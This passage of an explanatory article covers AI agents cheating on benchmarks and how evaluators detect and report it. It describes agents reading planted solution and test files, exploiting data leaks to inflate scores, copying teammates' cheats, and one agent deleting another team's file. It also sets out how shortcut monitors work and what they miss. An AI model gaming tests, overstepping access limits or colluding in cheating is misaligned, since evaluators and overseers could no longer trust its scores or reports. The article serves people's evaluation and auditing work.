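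Earlier estimates were much lower than the Dreadnode study's, both as a share of all runs and as a share of successful ones. NIST found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, while successful runs with cheating made up 15.4% of all runs in the Dreadnode study. Meerkat, another audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% in the Dreadnode study.

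Newer models probably explain part of the difference. NIST's logs came from older models, and CAISI found only two, o3 and GPT-5, that had solved Cybench tasks by cheating. It also found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common across its benchmarks. The definition matters too, because Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the run contains any sign of cheating, even if the cheating didn't produce the answer. They suggest that rules in other evaluations may have reduced cheating, but this can't explain NIST's low figure, since CAISI says its Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up answers.

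The 26.1% understates what the models would have scored without the shortcuts. When the researchers listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the models passed 34.4% of their attempts without cheating, so they could evidently solve some of the tasks on which they had cheated. By this comparison, cheating inflated the average score by about 7 points, not 15.

For some models, the difference is much larger. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without an instruction, only 8 of them cleanly. With a milder instruction it passed 20, all cleanly, so discarding its cheated passes would have hidden most of its ability. The researchers describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. With the same milder instruction, it had 9 clean passes. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance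 alone can change a result by about 4 tasks. Both models' clean passes increased by more than that.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

An auditor reading ordinary runs has to work out what counts as a shortcut. Researchers can avoid this by planting one and recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines a planted shortcut *h* as a test that a program can apply to every action:

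*h*(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the shortcut, and 0 otherwise

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied this to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could reach, and installed a monitor that logged any access to them. Five agents attempted every task with five levels of instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

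| Agent's model | No instruction | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't access solution or test files" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

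(The column headings shorten the instructions.)

The monitor can't detect other shortcuts, so the true rate of cheating may be higher. But it records only whether agents accessed the files, not whether the files affected the submission or its score, and agents in an earlier experiment often saw a planted solution without using it. The percentages therefore don't measure how much scores were inflated.

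Accessing the files is also weak evidence of bad intent when nobody has forbidden it. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without such an instruction, Claude Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, hid shortcuts in the data instead. In one of their three machine-learning tasks, an agent predicts a value *y* for records that belong to different entities, such as users or devices:

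*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

The agent can learn the first term from the features *x*, but they don't reveal the offset *b*ₑ, which is specific to each entity. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, the agent can estimate each offset by averaging that entity's training values. This improves the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test with new entities. A second task has near-copies of the test records in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can beat 50% without cheating.

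Model judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The hidden test shows that the public scores were misleading, but not that the agents knowingly cheated. The basic instructions were to get the lowest possible error, with no mention that the hidden test would have new entities. They even included a sample log entry about trying group averages. The judges could also count ordinary optimization as reward hacking if the result failed on the hidden test.

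Adding a rule that warned against entity overlap, duplicates and other shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no measurable difference.

### What instructions can and can't do

Instructions worked much better in the other two experiments. In the Dreadnode study, the share of runs in which agents tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with the mild instruction and to 8.5% with the severe one. In the planted-file experiment, four of the five agents almost stopped accessing the files once the instruction identified them.

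A plausible explanation for the difference is that an agent can easily recognize when it is opening a banned file, but to follow the rule in BaitBench it must notice that an ordinary modelling technique is exploiting the data. However, the experiments also used different models and tasks.

Designers usually can't warn agents about a specific shortcut, because they would remove it if they knew about it. The general warning is therefore the more realistic test, and agents that received it still accessed the planted files in 11.8% to 59.8% of runs. Specific rules can also leave gaps. For example, when GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it considered whether it was still allowed to run the files.

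CAISI recommends stating exactly the rules that evaluators will enforce, then failing runs that break them. An overly broad rule can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Instructions are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but they leave the shortcut available to later agents.

### Why a cheating rate doesn't show that a benchmark is sound

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. These are some of the results, including figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

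| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top models and the bottom two is far too large to be noise.

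These rates measure how inclined an agent is to cheat when it has the chance, not whether a benchmark gives it that chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash can't get a misleading score from a benchmark that has no shortcuts, however inclined it is to cheat. If a benchmark is flawed, GPT-6.2 Astra can get a misleading score without cheating, because one of its habits may happen to pass. BenchJack's audits show what a benchmark permits, regardless of which agent is tested.

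Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with a benchmark's score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. This matters to a company deciding whether to deploy the agent, but a benchmark designer can't use it to check whether a grader works.

A model's cheating rate on one test also doesn't predict its rate on another. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and opened the planted files in 30.7% of Roth and colleagues' runs without an instruction. They also ran it on EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, where it cheated on at most 2% of the tasks, and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and it cheated on at least 78%. The ranking of models changed too. Of the four models that took all of Roth and colleagues' three tests, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the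 planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

Cheating rates are still useful for deciding which runs to audit first. CAISI's *Background* notes that loopholes effectively penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions. If Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark with known flaws, Gemini's passes need especially close reading.

### A template for the report

A score is easier to judge when the report includes the checks behind it. Suppose that 30 of the invented agent's 200 dinner tasks contained a message from a friend naming the right table. The agent passed 24 of those 30, and the audit confirmed that 18 of the passes relied on the message. After the designer removed the message, the agent passed 16 of the 30.

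| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The pass rate, number of attempts and uncertainty | 72% (144 of 200), with a 95% interval of about 65% to 78% |
| Score without confirmed shortcuts | The score with those passes counted as failures, and the score after repair and rerun | 63% and 68% |
| Trivial-agent floor | Each trivial agent's score, beside the raw score and not subtracted from it | Do-nothing 0%, commonest-answer 31%, instruction-only 38% |
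| Persona effect | The drop without the persona, and the drop with another user's persona | 12 points and 27 points |
| State effect | The drop without the relevant state, and the result of a swap test | 31 points without the calendar; the report also gives the share of swapped tasks passed |
| Runs audited | How many, how the auditor chose them, who or what reviewed them, and the reviewers' error rates | All 144 passes and a random 28 of the 56 failures, reviewed by two models, with a person checking every flag |
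| Next audit | The events that will trigger it | The list below |

The corrected score of 63% is (144 − 18) / 200, the share of tasks that the agent passed without a confirmed shortcut. The corrected score of 68% is (144 − 24 + 16) / 200, an estimate of what the agent would score with the message gone. The designer has to rerun all 30 affected tasks, not just the 18, because the agent might have used the message on the others in ways the audit missed. The designer should also measure the effects of the persona and the calendar again after the repair, because the message may have helped the agent when either was missing, which would make those effects look too small.

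Auditing some failed runs is worthwhile because an auditor who reads only passes can lower a score but cannot find good work that the grader rejected. If there are too many runs to read, the auditor should read a random sample to estimate how common shortcuts are, and separately read suspicious runs to find new shortcuts. If reviewers find no shortcuts in 50 randomly chosen passes, up to about 6% of all passes could still involve shortcuts, or about 8% if reviewers miss a quarter of shortcuts.

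Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring changes. For a test of personal assistants, the full list would be:

- The designer changes a task, its starting state or the instructions, including to repair a flaw.
- The grader or the harness changes, or a different model plays the user or judges the answers.
- Someone tests a new agent, or gives an existing one new tools or internet access.
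- Solutions or grading code become public.
- Agents start working in teams or reading records of one another's runs.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. An audit of agents working separately is therefore poor evidence of how the same agents will behave in a team.

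Evaluators who save trajectories can recheck old scores when somebody discovers a new shortcut. The SWE-bench project publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that this allowed other people to assess the effect of a loophole in the projects' histories. Where the tasks must stay private, evaluators can publish the trajectories for a representative sample, along with their settings and how they reviewed the runs.
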